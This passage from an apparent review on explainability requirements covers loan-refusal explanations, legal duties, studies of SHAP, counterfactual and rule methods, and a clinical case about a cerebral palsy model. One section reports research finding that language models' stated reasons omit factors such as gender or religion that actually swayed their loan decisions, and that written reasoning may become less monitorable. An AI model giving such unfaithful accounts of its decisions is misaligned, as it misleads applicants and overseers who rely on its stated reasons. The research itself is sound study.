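The American rules also show why the lender should record the source of each requirement. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, in circulars from 2022 and 2023, told lenders they couldn't use a model's complexity as an excuse for failing to explain it. The bureau withdrew the circulars on 12 May 2025, but the statutory duty to give specific reasons remained. A lender that had recorded only the circulars as the source might have deleted a requirement it still had to meet. Colorado will add a broader duty to explain consequential decisions from 1 January 2027.

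Guideline E-23, from Canada's banking regulator, OSFI, deals with whole models. It takes effect in May 2027 and covers how banks and other financial institutions should develop, approve, monitor and retire their models. Explanations for this purpose mainly serve a bank's own staff and its supervisor, so a bank could follow the guideline and still have no useful explanation to give an applicant it refused.

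### Legal experts judge real explanations

State and colleagues wanted to know whether existing explanation methods satisfy the GDPR, so they showed the methods' outputs to legal experts. They contacted about 30 people, received nine usable questionnaires and held six follow-up interviews of about half an hour each. In the questionnaire, the experts acted as a bank's internal legal consultant. The bank had rejected a customer for credit using a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, and was going to explain the decision to the customer.

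Every expert saw a chart of global SHAP values, which show how much each factor matters across all customers. Each also saw two of three explanations of the individual decision: local SHAP values, counterfactuals (from DICE), or a pair of rules, one for refusal and one for approval (from LORE). They judged these explanations for two customers, one the bank had rightly rejected as high-risk and one it had rejected by mistake.

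| Output | Experts | What they thought | What they found missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global SHAP | 9 | Not enough for a customer to understand or contest the decision | Anything about this customer |
| Local SHAP | 8 | Evenly divided on whether it would help a customer contest the decision | More about the individual factors, and plain text to go with the chart |
| DICE | 6 | A small majority thought it would help a customer contest the decision | How the method works and how it chose its examples |
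| LORE | 4 | Anything from no help to very helpful | What would happen if something else about the customer changed |

The experts generally found the outputs hard to understand, and one said that even a lawyer who had read a paper or two was struggling. They mostly preferred explanations of the individual decision, though some wanted these combined with information about the whole model. Many asked for explanations in ordinary written text.

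They also left out the reasons behind the decision. Two interviewees argued strongly that the bank should justify the refusal as well as explain how the model arrived at it. One expert thought the DICE output seemed "great to make a customer happy" because it told the customer how to improve their chances, but found that it didn't help anyone assess the risk of discrimination.

State and colleagues couldn't declare any of the methods compliant because the experts disagreed and neither the GDPR nor the official guidance specified what an explanation had to contain. The experts judged each output largely by whether it would help a customer exercise their rights, which depends on the rest of the letter, what is at stake and other laws, such as those against discrimination. A SHAP chart might be acceptable if the letter interprets it and useless otherwise, so it may not make sense to ask whether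 SHAP itself complies.

The experts gave much the same answers about the correct and the mistaken rejection. State and colleagues conclude that the amount of information a bank owes doesn't depend on the outcome. This is a reasonable legal position, but the finding also shows a limit of these methods. They describe how the model reached its decision, but the customer can't tell from that whether the decision was right.

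The study collected only four opinions on LORE, too few to support a ranking of the methods. State and colleagues recruited through their own professional network, reached mostly academics, and admit that some of their questions were leading. They also told the experts to assume that the bank's explanations were truthful. No borrowers took part, so the study records what lawyers expect an ordinary customer to understand, and one interviewee doubted that an average user exists.

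### Different laws need different properties

A lender may have to give explanations under several areas of law, and Fresz and colleagues show that one explanation is unlikely to satisfy them all. They took 12 properties of explanations from an earlier review, added five about how companies produce and use explanations, and worked out which of these properties three areas of law would require.

One of these areas is company law. In its 2011 ISION judgment, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that directors who rely on outside experts must carefully check whether the advice is plausible. Fresz and colleagues apply this to directors who rely on a model. They argue that a director also has to look for wrong assumptions, missing information and contradictions in the advice itself, whereas some legal scholars think it is enough to compare the advice with the director's own knowledge of the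 market.

| | Company directors | People affected by a decision | Product safety and liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Check that the model's advice is plausible | Understand a decision and object to it | Show, as far as possible, that the model has no defects |
| Readers | Laypeople and specialists in the subject | Laypeople | Machine learning experts |
| Does it have to be complete? | As far as the reader can cope | As far as the reader can cope | No, if it reveals the relevant defects |
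| Must it be the same every time? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Recommended explanations | Feature attributions or similar | Counterfactuals together with feature attributions | Interpretable models or explanations of the whole model |

An applicant who received two different reasons for the same refusal wouldn't know which one to contest, but a developer looking for defects can run an inconsistent explanation method several times, and each run may reveal something new.

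All three areas require faithfulness, which Fresz and colleagues call correctness. Most current methods can't guarantee it, so Fresz and colleagues would accept agreement between several methods instead. This is the weakest part of their scheme, because they concede that methods can agree and still be wrong, and a court that wants to know what the lender did may not be satisfied with such agreement.

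Fresz and colleagues think the applicant needs an explanation of one decision, whereas Sheh and Monteath count GDPR compliance among the uses that call for an explanation of the whole model and how it came about. The Dun & Bradstreet judgment fits Fresz and colleagues' reading better, since it concerns how a company reached a specific result.

Even a faithful explanation of one decision can be of little use if the model is complicated. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) count an explanation as informative only if it narrows down how the model could treat other cases more than the decision alone does. They prove that SHAP values and counterfactuals fail this test for some common types of model unless the model's complexity is limited.

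With the loan formula, an applicant who learns that an income of 47.5 would have been enough knows that 48 would be enough too, but with an unrestricted model, an income of 48 could lead to another refusal. Günther and colleagues also prove that explanations become informative when the model is simple or stable enough, and they suggest telling people how stable the model is. A lender that expects applicants to act on its explanations therefore has good reason to keep the model simple.

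### Are technical explanations a "regulatory fiction"?

Górski believes that companies are giving consumers explanations they can't do much with. Like Miller and colleagues, he thinks the people who build explanation methods designed them largely for themselves. A bank that passes these explanations on formally complies with the transparency rules but doesn't help its customers, which he calls a "regulatory fiction".

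Górski borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, which is how someone reached a conclusion, and the context of justification, which is the reasons that support it. People expect a judge to give the facts of the case, the relevant law and an argument that connects them to the outcome, not a record of the judge's brain activity during the trial. Górski thinks a bank owes its customers a similar justification, and that the credit directive, read broadly, already requires one.

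A technical explanation would give the refused applicant her score and the effect of each figure. A justification would also include the lender's reasons for considering those figures relevant to repayment, the rules it had to follow, and its reasons for refusing her the loan. She could then challenge the lender's reasoning. The legal experts in State and colleagues' study asked for much the same kind of justification.

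Górski's evidence is less direct. He cites studies, some of them his, in which lawyers struggled to understand the outputs of methods such as LIME and SHAP. Those lawyers were looking at marked passages of text and at tax cases, so the studies don't show how well borrowers would understand a short letter about income and debt.

He also doesn't discuss the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, although it supports part of his argument. The Court has ruled out complex formulas as explanations, so a bank that sends one to a customer isn't complying even formally.

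The more serious difficulty is that a justification can be convincing and lawful but have nothing to do with the model. The lender could write that the applicant's employment looked unstable, a respectable reason for refusal, even though the model's formula doesn't include employment stability. A judge's written reasons matter because a higher court can overturn the judgment if they don't hold up, but the lender's model would go on refusing people in the same way whatever reasons the lender put in the letter.

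Górski suggests that language models could write justifications from the facts of the case and the outputs of explanation methods. Because language models can make things up, he suggests logical rules as a safeguard. This would work only if someone checks the justification against a faithful explanation, so the technical work he criticises is still necessary. Whoever reviews the applicant's complaint needs to see that explanation, though the applicant may not.

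Other researchers propose less drastic answers. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) favours methods that present explanations as arguments, which people can challenge and are closer to legal reasoning. Hummel and colleagues think explanation methods can help organisations meet some of their obligations under the AI Act if the organisations also have technical standards, risk management and legal assessments.

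Some critics go further than Górski. *An Uninterpretable Right* calls rights to an explanation "reassuring but ultimately misleading", because legal and machine reasoning are so different. *Lost in Translation* (2024) urges regulators to reconsider whether to pursue explainability and the right to an explanation at all. But if a lender records that an applicant has been in her job for two years instead of 12, she needs to see that number, whether or not the model reasons like a lawyer.

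### What the law leaves open

The lender still has many decisions to make. Górski lists what "logic" could cover, from a bare statement that AI was involved to a full mathematical description. The Court has ruled out the most technical versions, and a bare statement wouldn't explain how the lender used a person's data, but many options remain between them. *The Right to an Explanation in Practice*, which examines cases from courts and data protection authorities across the EU, finds open questions about the right's scope and content and how to balance it against other interests. According to the paper, similar questions are likely to arise about the AI Act.

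None of the four provisions specifies how many applicants must understand an explanation, how to measure their understanding, or how inaccurate a feature attribution may be. In the loan example, the lender chose to require that nine out of ten applicants can repeat the letter correctly. That may be a good requirement, but the lender shouldn't present it as a legal standard. European standards bodies are working out the details of the AI Act's technical requirements. The articles that Hummel and colleagues list for this work don't include Article 86, so those standards may not cover what the lender should write to an applicant.

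When the lender sets its own limits, it also has to make sure they're achievable. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) shows mathematically that a rule can be impossible to meet if it limits both the complexity of an explanation and its error. A one-page letter can describe the three-term formula exactly, but it may be impossible to describe a large neural network accurately enough in a letter of that length. In that case, the lender has to allow longer explanations, accept more error or use a simpler model.

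### Whose interests a legal reading can miss

A team that took its stakeholders only from the AI Act would concentrate on the organisations that develop AI systems (providers) and those that use them (deployers). Hummel and colleagues compared the act with a stakeholder analysis of a hospital system that predicts how long intensive-care patients will need to stay. The hospital's management is the deployer and has many duties. The clinicians who use the predictions appear in the act mainly as people who must be able to oversee the system, and the patients have no say in how it works.

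Loan officers are in much the same position as the clinicians. The law may require that they be able to oversee the scoring system, but it doesn't ensure that they get an explanation in time for a phone call with an angry applicant, or one that helps them compare the score with the applicant's file.

Hummel and colleagues hope explainability researchers will represent the people the act leaves out. Their own project shows how difficult that is. They held a workshop with clinicians and machine learning researchers, interviewed clinicians and followed one on a ward round. They list correctness and fairness as the patients' needs, but they don't report asking any patients.

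The EU rights to an explanation of a refusal mostly depend on a request, which favours applicants who know their rights and are confident enough to use them. Under the credit directive, the lender must at least tell a refused applicant that it used automated processing and how to contest the decision. But none of the four provisions clearly requires the lender to tell the applicant what would get them approved next time.

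The rights also belong to individuals. None of the four provisions clearly entitles young applicants to see refusal rates by age, which would show whether the formula rejects them more often than older applicants.

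## Starting from the explanations that models can produce

An outputs-first team starts by looking at explanations of its own model. A lender that starts from people's needs, by contrast, can interview dozens of applicants and read every relevant law without looking at one. Practitioners who choose an explanation method because it is popular or easy to install have begun the outputs-first approach, but it involves several more steps.

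### From an output to a requirement

1. List the explanations that the model and the available tools can produce, and generate each of them for a few real cases.
2. Write down the question that each output can answer, in words a stakeholder might use.
3. Check that the output is faithful. With the loan formula, this takes a calculator. With a neural network, the team can change an input that the explanation marks as important and see whether the decision changes.
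4. Ask stakeholders what they want to know, then show them the outputs and give them a realistic task, such as deciding whether to contest a refusal.
5. Write requirements from what they use, what they reject and what they ask for next.

The team checks explanations for faithfulness before showing them to stakeholders, because stakeholders usually can't check this themselves. If applicants liked the false letter about debt, the team could end up requiring more letters like it.

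People's follow-up questions can be especially useful. An applicant who learns that her income lowered her score by 0.4 points may ask, "Compared with whom?" Few people would think of that question before seeing the number.

### Turning methods into questions

Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) worked out the second step in detail in *Questioning the AI*. They took explanation methods from published surveys and sorted them by what a user would see, ignoring technical differences that matter only to data scientists. They then matched each method to the questions it can answer, using question types from earlier research. This table shows part of their mapping, with questions the loan applicant might ask.

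| Output | Type of question | What the applicant might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of each factor across the whole model | How | "What do you look at when you decide?" |
| Attribution for one decision | Why | "What pulled my score down?" |
| Rule that covers her case | Why, How to still be this | "What could change without changing your answer?" |
| Plot of how the result moves with one input | What if, How to be that, How to still be this | "What if I paid off half my debt?" |
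| Counterfactual | Why, Why not, How to be that | "What would have got me approved?" |
| Similar case with a different result | Why, Why not, How to be that | "Who got a loan with figures close to mine?" |

"How to be that" questions are about what would have to change to get a different result, and "How to still be this" questions are about what could change without affecting the result. People may not think to ask the second kind, but the answers can be valuable. For instance, if the applicant had seen a rule that gave the same result whatever her debt, she would have known that paying it off wasn't enough.

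Liao and colleagues added three types of question to these six, about the training data, the model's output and its performance. They wrote a leading question and a few examples for each of the nine types, and called the result a question bank.

They then interviewed 20 people who worked on the design of AI products at IBM, including tools for doctors and supply-chain managers. They asked which questions users had about the AI before showing cards with the questions from the bank, plus a blank card. The interviews produced 170 user questions, of which 124 fitted one of the nine types. Liao and colleagues set aside 22 of the other 46 as too specific to one product, and grouped the remaining 24 into five new types. These included questions about how the system changes over time, what its terms mean and what other users had experienced.

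The bank covered 73% of the questions, meaning that they fitted one of its nine types, but explanation methods could not necessarily answer them all. Three of the types are about information that people have to write down themselves, such as where the training data came from. When users asked about a model's output, they mostly wanted to know how to make the best use of it. Even a "why" question could go unanswered. A practitioner working on a sales tool complained that LIME might attribute a garment's poor expected sales to its boot cut without answering "would it be different if it was a skinny cut?"

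The practitioners ranked "why" questions near the top. Counterfactual questions ranked lower and made up only three of the 170 user questions. Yet once they saw the cards, several practitioners thought of uses for counterfactuals, such as letting a supply-chain manager try out different scenarios. This supports the argument that people don't ask for what they have never seen. It's only moderate support, though, because the practitioners all worked for one company and were guessing what their users would like.

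### Showing lay people the cards

Jin, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Invisible Users*, showed the outputs to lay people. In 2019, for a study known as EUCA (End-User-Centered Explainable AI), they interviewed 32 adults with no technical knowledge of AI for about an hour each. They used paper storyboards to present four tasks in which an AI system would help: estimating the price of a house, predicting the risk of diabetes, deciding whether to buy a self-driving car, and learning to recognise birds for an exam.

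In the first round of each interview, the researchers named a goal, such as detecting bias, and asked what information the participant would need for it. In the second round, they gave a five-minute tutorial on a set of cards, each showing one form of explanation or some background information. They then asked the participant to choose and rank cards for each goal. Participants could also alter the cards or draw new ones.

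The researchers collected 248 sets of choices across 11 goals. The table shows how often participants chose each of five cards for four of the goals.

| Card | Improve their own result (22 sets) | Understand an unexpected prediction (46) | Decide how far to trust the AI (38) | Write a report (14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 50% | 61% | 45% | 36% |
| Counterfactual example | 82% | 28% | 18% | 29% |
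| Similar example | 36% | 54% | 39% | 36% |
| Decision rule | 14% | 33% | 42% | 86% |
| The model's performance | 18% | 43% | 53% | 0% |

Feature attribution was the most popular card overall, and participants chose it at least half the time for eight of the 11 goals. A lender that chose explanations by overall popularity would put attributions in its refusal letters and leave out counterfactuals, which participants clearly preferred for improving their own results. The percentages are rough because some are based on only 14 sets of choices and each participant contributed several sets.

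The comments explain some of the choices. Participants liked attributions because they could compare the AI's ranking of the factors with their own, but tended to assume that the factors were independent and caused the outcome, which an attribution doesn't establish. Seven of the 32 found decision trees hard to interpret, and only seven clearly understood that a "typical example" represents a whole category.

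Some participants asked for things that weren't on any card. After seeing typical examples, people asked for untypical ones, such as an example of how the self-driving car would cope at night. Those who wanted to improve their results ignored factors they couldn't control and asked for ones they could. In separate work, Jin and others developed three new algorithms from requests like these. One lets users choose which factors a counterfactual may change.

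EUCA has two weaknesses as a guide for the lender. Participants imagined themselves in the situations, so hypothetical bias is likely, and no task involved being refused anything. The cards were also illustrations made for the study, so participants could judge whether a form of explanation was clear and useful, but could not find out that an explanation was wrong.

### Why both studies mix the two starting points

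Liao and colleagues built their materials from existing methods, as an outputs-first team would, and so did Jin and colleagues. But both groups asked open questions before showing the materials, as a needs-first team would. Without that step, Liao and colleagues would have had little chance of finding the 46 that didn't fit. Obaidi and colleagues' advice to introduce a taxonomy late follows the same reasoning.

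Liao and colleagues also suggest using their question bank by starting from users' needs. A designer would find out from users which type of question matters most, look up the methods that can answer it, and choose among them with a data scientist.

The two starting points are hard to separate even in the results of EUCA. EUCA includes comments about the cards in its findings on what people need for each goal, so some of those needs may have occurred to people only after they saw the cards. This hardly matters to a team that just wants good requirements, but it means neither study can show which starting point yields more of them.

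### One refusal, two different second reasons

Feature attribution lists reasons in order, which makes it seem well suited to a refusal letter, but the order can depend on a choice of reference that the applicant never sees. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every such attribution compares a prediction with a reference, such as the average case. The attributions often have to add up to the difference between the two.

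Anyone can work out each input's contribution in the loan formula by hand. It is the applicant's figure minus the reference group's average, multiplied by the input's weight. Her income of 30 is 10 below the average applicant's, so income contributes 0.04 × (30 − 40) = −0.4. SHAP gives the same numbers for a formula like this one if it uses the same reference group.

| | The applicant | Average applicant | Attribution | Average approved applicant | Attribution |
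|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 | 40 | −0.4 | 50 | −0.8 |
| Debt | 12 | 10 | −0.1 | 2 | −0.5 |
| Years in the job | 2 | 5 | −0.3 | 3 | −0.1 |
| Score | 0.8 | 1.6 | −0.8 in total | 2.2 | −1.4 in total |

Income is the most important factor in both comparisons. When she is compared with all applicants, her short time in the job matters much more than her debt, and when she is compared with approved applicants, the reverse is true. She might respond to a letter based on the first comparison by staying in her job longer, and to one based on the second by paying off her debt.

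Both columns are correct, and nobody can tell from the numbers alone which comparison she needs. The average approved applicant scores 2.2, far more than the 1.5 she needed, so the total of −1.4 makes her look twice as far from approval as she was, even though the approved group seems the natural comparison for somebody asking why she wasn't approved. A loan officer who wants to know what is unusual about her file might find the average applicant more helpful. If the lender compared her with applicants who only just passed, as the American rules allow, debt and years in the job would tie for second place at −0.2 each.

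Sarpong and Commey also list a reference that many tools use, in which every input is zero. Compared with someone who has no income, no debt and no time in the job, the applicant gets +1.2 for income, −0.6 for debt and +0.2 for years in the job. Debt is now the only thing that counts against her. A developer could compute this attribution perfectly and still write a letter that blames her debt, much like the false letter.

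A developer can also choose the comparison group by accident. A lender's training data often includes only people who got loans, since nobody knows whether the others would have repaid theirs. A developer who uses a sample of that data is comparing applicants with approved borrowers, without having meant to. Any requirement for an attribution should name the comparison group, and so should the letter.

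### When methods disagree

Sarpong and Commey describe choices besides the reference that can change an attribution, including what it means for an input to be "absent". One version of SHAP replaces the absent input with values from the reference group. Another uses the average result among people who share the inputs that are present. The two versions give the same attributions only if the inputs are unrelated to each other.

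Suppose the lender also recorded each applicant's age but didn't use it in the formula. The replacement version would always give age an attribution of zero. The other version could attribute part of a 23-year-old's low score to her age, because people that age tend to have spent less time in their jobs. A lawyer might want to know about that connection, but an applicant would reasonably conclude that the lender had scored her on her age.

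Methods disagree, which isn't surprising with so many choices. Sarpong and Commey cite a study in which Krishna and others compared six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) notes that practitioners can't reliably resolve such disagreements.

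Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which method is correct usually makes little sense, because each one answers a slightly different question. That's convincing when the methods disagree because they use different reference groups or treat missing inputs differently. The team can start by rerunning the methods with the same reference group to see how much of the disagreement goes away. But methods such as LIME also approximate the model, and the approximation can be bad. Any remaining disagreement is a reason to test each method's faithfulness before showing anything to applicants.

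Choosing one method doesn't fully solve the problem, because another model might make the same decisions for different reasons. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* finds that models that agree in their predictions can still differ in their attributions. The lender could have fitted a formula that gave more weight to debt and less to income, and still refused exactly the same people. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) concludes that even a faithful explanation can be arbitrary in this sense if it is produced after training. The applicant can still demand to know what the lender's actual model did, but the answer doesn't prove that her income, more than her debt, makes her a bad risk.

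### Language models can give a reason for almost anything

When LIME can't answer a question, the team at least finds out. A language model will usually answer whatever an applicant asks, such as how often the lender refuses people her age, even if it has no figures to go on. If Liao and colleagues' practitioners had put their 46 leftover questions to a language model, it would probably have given fluent replies to most of them.

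Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested how well language models' stated reasons match their decisions, using loans as one of three examples. They asked seven models to approve or reject up to 2,500 invented loan applications, reasoning in writing. They created two versions of each application that differed in one respect, such as the applicant's gender or the formality of the writing. They looked for differences that shifted the decisions but that the models cited in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

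Five of the seven models approved women about 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points more often than men, and mostly didn't give gender as a reason. Three favoured applicants with better English. In one pair of applications that differed only in a sentence about religion, Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one and approved the other without citing religion in either case. It treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in the rejection and a minor one in the approval, though either explanation would have looked sensible by itself.

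These effects are small, and about a third of those detected across the three tasks have 95% confidence intervals that include zero. The software that judged whether a model had cited a factor matched human judges 84% of the time. Still, when the researchers planted hidden biases in a model, their method found 85% of them. They also cite a 2025 hiring study by Karvonen and Marks, which found larger effects of 6% to 12%. The models in both studies are fairly old, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones.

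Mayne, Kang and colleagues are more optimistic in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026). They reason that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They asked 18 language models to make decisions about health, business and ethics, and to explain those decisions. Five other language models then predicted each model's decision in a slightly different case, once without the explanation and once with it.

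The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

Gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If observers are right 75% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the explanation removes 5 of the 25 percentage points of error, a gain of 20%. The 18 models' explanations produced gains of 11% to 37%. A model's own explanation helped more than one written by a different model that had given the same answer, even if the other model was stronger.

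But between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five observers predicted wrongly. The rate was about 7% for the most capable models. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and steering it into four women. It let the car continue, saying it should not intervene. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it intervened and steered the car into the men.

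The two studies are compatible, because an explanation can help observers predict most decisions and still omit something that changes two in every hundred. That explanation might satisfy a developer who wants a general idea of how a model behaves, but a regulator looking for discrimination is interested in those two cases.

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, consider it unlikely that a language model can observe its own decision process, because it generates the explanation in the same way as the answer. In Mayne and colleagues' comparison with outside models, a model's own explanations were more informative, which is evidence against the strongest version of this view. Both groups agree that a model's stated reasons can be wrong. Herrewijnen and colleagues also cite studies in which people found explanations persuasive even though the model's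 answer was incorrect.

Reading the reasoning a model writes before its answer isn't a complete solution either. The unstated factors that Arcuschin and colleagues found were missing from this kind of text. Written reasoning may also become less informative, because OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models are getting better at solving problems without writing their reasoning down.

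### Requirements based on fluent text

Suppose the lender shows applicants some explanations from a language model and asks what they like about them. They might praise the friendly tone, the short paragraphs and the two clear reasons. The team could turn these preferences into requirements, but a model could meet all of them while giving reasons that had nothing to do with the decision.

A requirement for text like this needs to cover the decision as well as the wording. For example: "In tests with pairs of applications that differ in one respect, any factor that changes the approval rate by more than one percentage point must appear among the stated reasons." The lender chooses the one-point limit. If the factor is gender, adding it to the letter wouldn't be enough, and the lender would have to fix or replace the model.

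A model could also satisfy such a condition too easily by mentioning everything. In Arcuschin and colleagues' study, Grok 4.1 Fast brought up demographic factors much more often than the other models, and in loan cases it mentioned them only to call them irrelevant. The lender should therefore also test whether changing a stated reason changes some decisions.

The lender would be safer using the formula to make the decision and a language model only to put the numbers into words. Even then, Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that the model can leave things out or invent causes, and they recommend strict instructions, a fixed format and a check of the finished text. With three inputs, though, the lender could instead write a template and fill in the numbers.

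Herrewijnen and colleagues also propose treating a language model's reasons as arguments for a person to weigh. A loan officer could ask for the best case for and against approving an application, check both against the file, and then decide. The arguments wouldn't have to describe how any model reached a result, because nobody would present them that way. They could help the officer, but the lender couldn't send them to the applicant as an explanation of how it decided.

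### How to recognise a bad requirement

An outputs-first project can go wrong in several ways that the team can spot in its own documents and test results.

| What has gone wrong | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The requirement restates a tool's features | It names a chart or method but nobody who needs it | Remove the tool's name and see whether a need remains |
| Needs that no tool addresses have gone unrecorded | Every need on the list has a matching output | Go back to what people asked for before they saw the outputs |
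| Methods disagree | The second reason changes with the method or comparison group | Use the same reference, then test faithfulness |
| The text is persuasive but unfaithful | People rate it highly, but changing the stated reason never changes the decision | Reject the text, however popular it is |

"The system must display SHAP values for all three inputs" is typical of requirements that restate a tool's features. A developer can meet it by installing the software, and an applicant who can't read the chart has no grounds for complaint. The team could replace it with "A refused applicant can name the figure that lowered her score the most compared with applicants who only just passed." This version specifies who has to understand what, and the lender can meet it with a chart, a sentence or a phone call.

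Needs are harder to notice when they are missing from the requirements. A team that recorded only reactions to its outputs would probably leave out an applicant's questions about refusal rates by age and where to contest the decision. Yet the lender could answer the first from its records and the second with a line in the letter.

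## Watching experts use a working system

Experts can find it especially hard to say what they need explained, because much of their skill lies in judgments they never put into words. Sporsem and colleagues spent 18 months following developers who worked with a Norwegian hospital. The developers began with explanation methods, then questioned the clinicians directly, but made progress only when they took a bare prototype into the clinic and watched the clinicians use it.

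### A model that was hard to explain

The system estimates a baby's risk of cerebral palsy, the most common physical disability in childhood, from a three-minute video. Nine in ten infants in the hospital's screening programme don't have it, but clinicians usually can't diagnose it confidently until a child is one or two. An earlier answer would spare most parents a long wait and let treatment start while the child's brain is most adaptable. One clinician described the assessment as a "gut feeling" that comes from observing the child.

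*Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Method to Predict Cerebral Palsy* (Groos, Adde and colleagues, 2022) describes how the model works. Software tracks 19 points on the baby's body and divides the recording into five-second windows. Seventy neural networks estimate the risk in each window, and the model takes the median of their estimates. The baby's overall score is the median across windows. In a test on 139 infants, the model detected 15 of the 21 who had cerebral palsy and raised seven false alarms. It was about as accurate as trained observers, but the researchers didn't establish which movements it relied on.

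Others on the project tried to find out with CAM and Grad-CAM, two feature attribution methods that colour each body point by how much it contributes to the predicted risk. In *Evaluating Explainable AI Methods in Deep Learning Models for Early Detection of Cerebral Palsy*, Pellano, Strümke and colleagues (2024) found that both methods did better than random colouring on tests of faithfulness and stability.

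A later test was less reassuring. In *Towards Biomarker Discovery for Early Cerebral Palsy Detection*, Pellano, Strümke and colleagues (2025) sped up or slowed down different body points and recalculated the risk. In high-risk windows, both methods highlighted the head and nearby points, but changing the speed of those points left the risk at about 89%. Speeding up the rest of the body could bring it below 20%.

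The rest of the body includes all four limbs, so that comparison favours it, and Pellano and colleagues suggest that their changes may not capture the complexity of head movements. Still, a clinician who trusted the colours might have studied the baby's head while the model was responding mainly to its arms and legs.

Sporsem and colleagues report that explanation methods weren't enough to satisfy the clinicians. But they don't describe anyone using the coloured maps with patients, so the case doesn't directly compare those maps with what came later.

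### Nine infants

The team next asked the clinicians what explanations they would need in order to trust the system. The clinicians couldn't say, even when shown mock-ups, and found the exercise an interruption. Building several explanations and comparing them in a laboratory would have cost too much. The developers decided instead to show the predicted risk with no explanation, hoping that the clinicians' questions would reveal what was missing.

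The head of the clinic allowed the development team to test the system on ten infants, and the team recruited nine. Three clinicians took part. They saw each prediction only after deciding on the child's treatment, then discussed it with the developers, who chose what to build before the next infant arrived. Sporsem and colleagues interviewed the development team eight times and observed ten of its meetings. One of the researchers also spent 73 hours in scrubs observing the clinicians.

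The team learned little from the first infant. The model estimated the risk at 1%, the clinicians agreed, and nobody had any questions. The second infant also scored 1%, but the clinicians had noticed slightly worrying signs and planned another examination in three months. The model's confidence bothered Hanne, a specialist in cerebral palsy. "Is it possible for me to see what the model has seen?" she asked. The developers concluded that she wanted to compare the model's estimate with her own judgment and didn't need the technical details.

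They then spent three days watching the clinicians work. One clinician thought a baby showed signs of cerebral palsy, and her two colleagues disagreed. She played them a ten-second clip three times, pointing at the screen and making suggestive noises, until both said they saw it, though nobody put into words what "it" was. The developers guessed that clinicians might treat the model the same way if it could direct them to a clip.

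For the third infant, they added a graph of the risk in each five-second window. The overall score was 8%, and Hanne wondered why it wasn't 0% or 1%. The graph rose towards the end, so she and a colleague replayed the last 30 seconds. They noticed a clenched fist and the position of a foot, and explained that a clenched fist is usually just chance unless there are other signs. Hanne said that she could now compare her own observations with the model's.

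The clinicians used the graph in much the same way for five of the remaining infants and broadly agreed with the model each time. Their first serious disagreement with it was over infant 8. The model gave a risk of 76%, far above its cut-off of 35%, while the clinicians had judged the risk to be low. Hanne's first thought was "what did I miss?" She watched the video again and assessed the baby's movements in more detail, and the baby scored poorly. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but they decided to monitor the child more closely.

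The developers had assumed that clinicians would want to know about the model's inner workings, but several developers later realised that they had wanted those explanations themselves. The team already had the explanation that clinicians would find useful, the graph, because Groos and colleagues had published similar graphs for two infants in 2022. The developers had to watch clinicians work to find out what the graph was useful for.

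### Evidence instead of a recommendation

Sporsem and colleagues call what the team discovered an evaluative requirement. It states what evidence a system must show, and what users must be able to do with that evidence, so that users can test and revise their own judgment against the system's output. Here it might read, "Clinicians must be able to find the clips with the highest predicted risk and replay them as often as they like."

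The idea comes from *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023), which describes two friends. Bluster always tells you what to do and then defends that advice. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you evidence for and against it. Miller argues that most tools for explaining AI resemble Bluster. People accept wrong recommendations or ignore right ones, and adding an explanation often makes little difference.

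He proposes "evaluative AI", which works more like Prudence. Suppose a doctor has to decide which of seven conditions a skin lesion is. The tool highlights three plausible ones without choosing between them, and the doctor picks one to examine. For basal cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer, the tool might list scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for it, and itchiness and an asymmetric shape as evidence against it. The doctor can then examine the other two in the same way.

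Miller recommends this approach for fairly serious, infrequent decisions where a person is accountable and has time to explore the options. He concedes that it takes more effort and that people may ignore evidence as readily as recommendations. At one of his talks, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster, but this may not predict what they would use. He also cites experiments in which people least liked the designs that did most to stop them from following bad advice.

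*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence. In its experiments, people who saw evidence for and against each hypothesis made more accurate decisions than people who got a recommendation or only an explanation. The evidence group also relied on the AI less, which made them slightly more likely than the recommendation group to reject it when it was right.

The Norwegian graph only partly fits Miller's idea. The system still gives a single score and doesn't list evidence for or against any conclusion. The graph shows where the model finds risk but not why, so the clinicians supply the evidence themselves by watching the video.

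### A clenched fist the model couldn't detect

Hanne's response to the third infant shows how easily people can fill that gap. The model tracks wrists and ankles but no fingers or toes, so it can't have detected a clenched fist. At most, it detected an arm movement that happened at the same time. The clip probably didn't explain the 8% either. If the clinic's version calculated the overall score as Groos and colleagues describe, the score was a median, so a brief rise at the end of a three-minute video would barely have changed it.

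Sporsem and colleagues warn of this danger in general terms, calling it an illusion of understanding. Clinicians may assume that the model reasons as they do, and so give its output too much weight. When the output conflicts with their own judgment, they may assume they are wrong.

Hanne's first reaction to infant 8 fits that description, though she may have been right to look again. Seven of the model's 22 alarms (32%) in the 2022 test were false. About 15% of the infants in that test had cerebral palsy. If only 10% had it, the same error rates would make about 43% of alarms false. Sporsem and colleagues don't report whether infant 8 went on to develop the condition.

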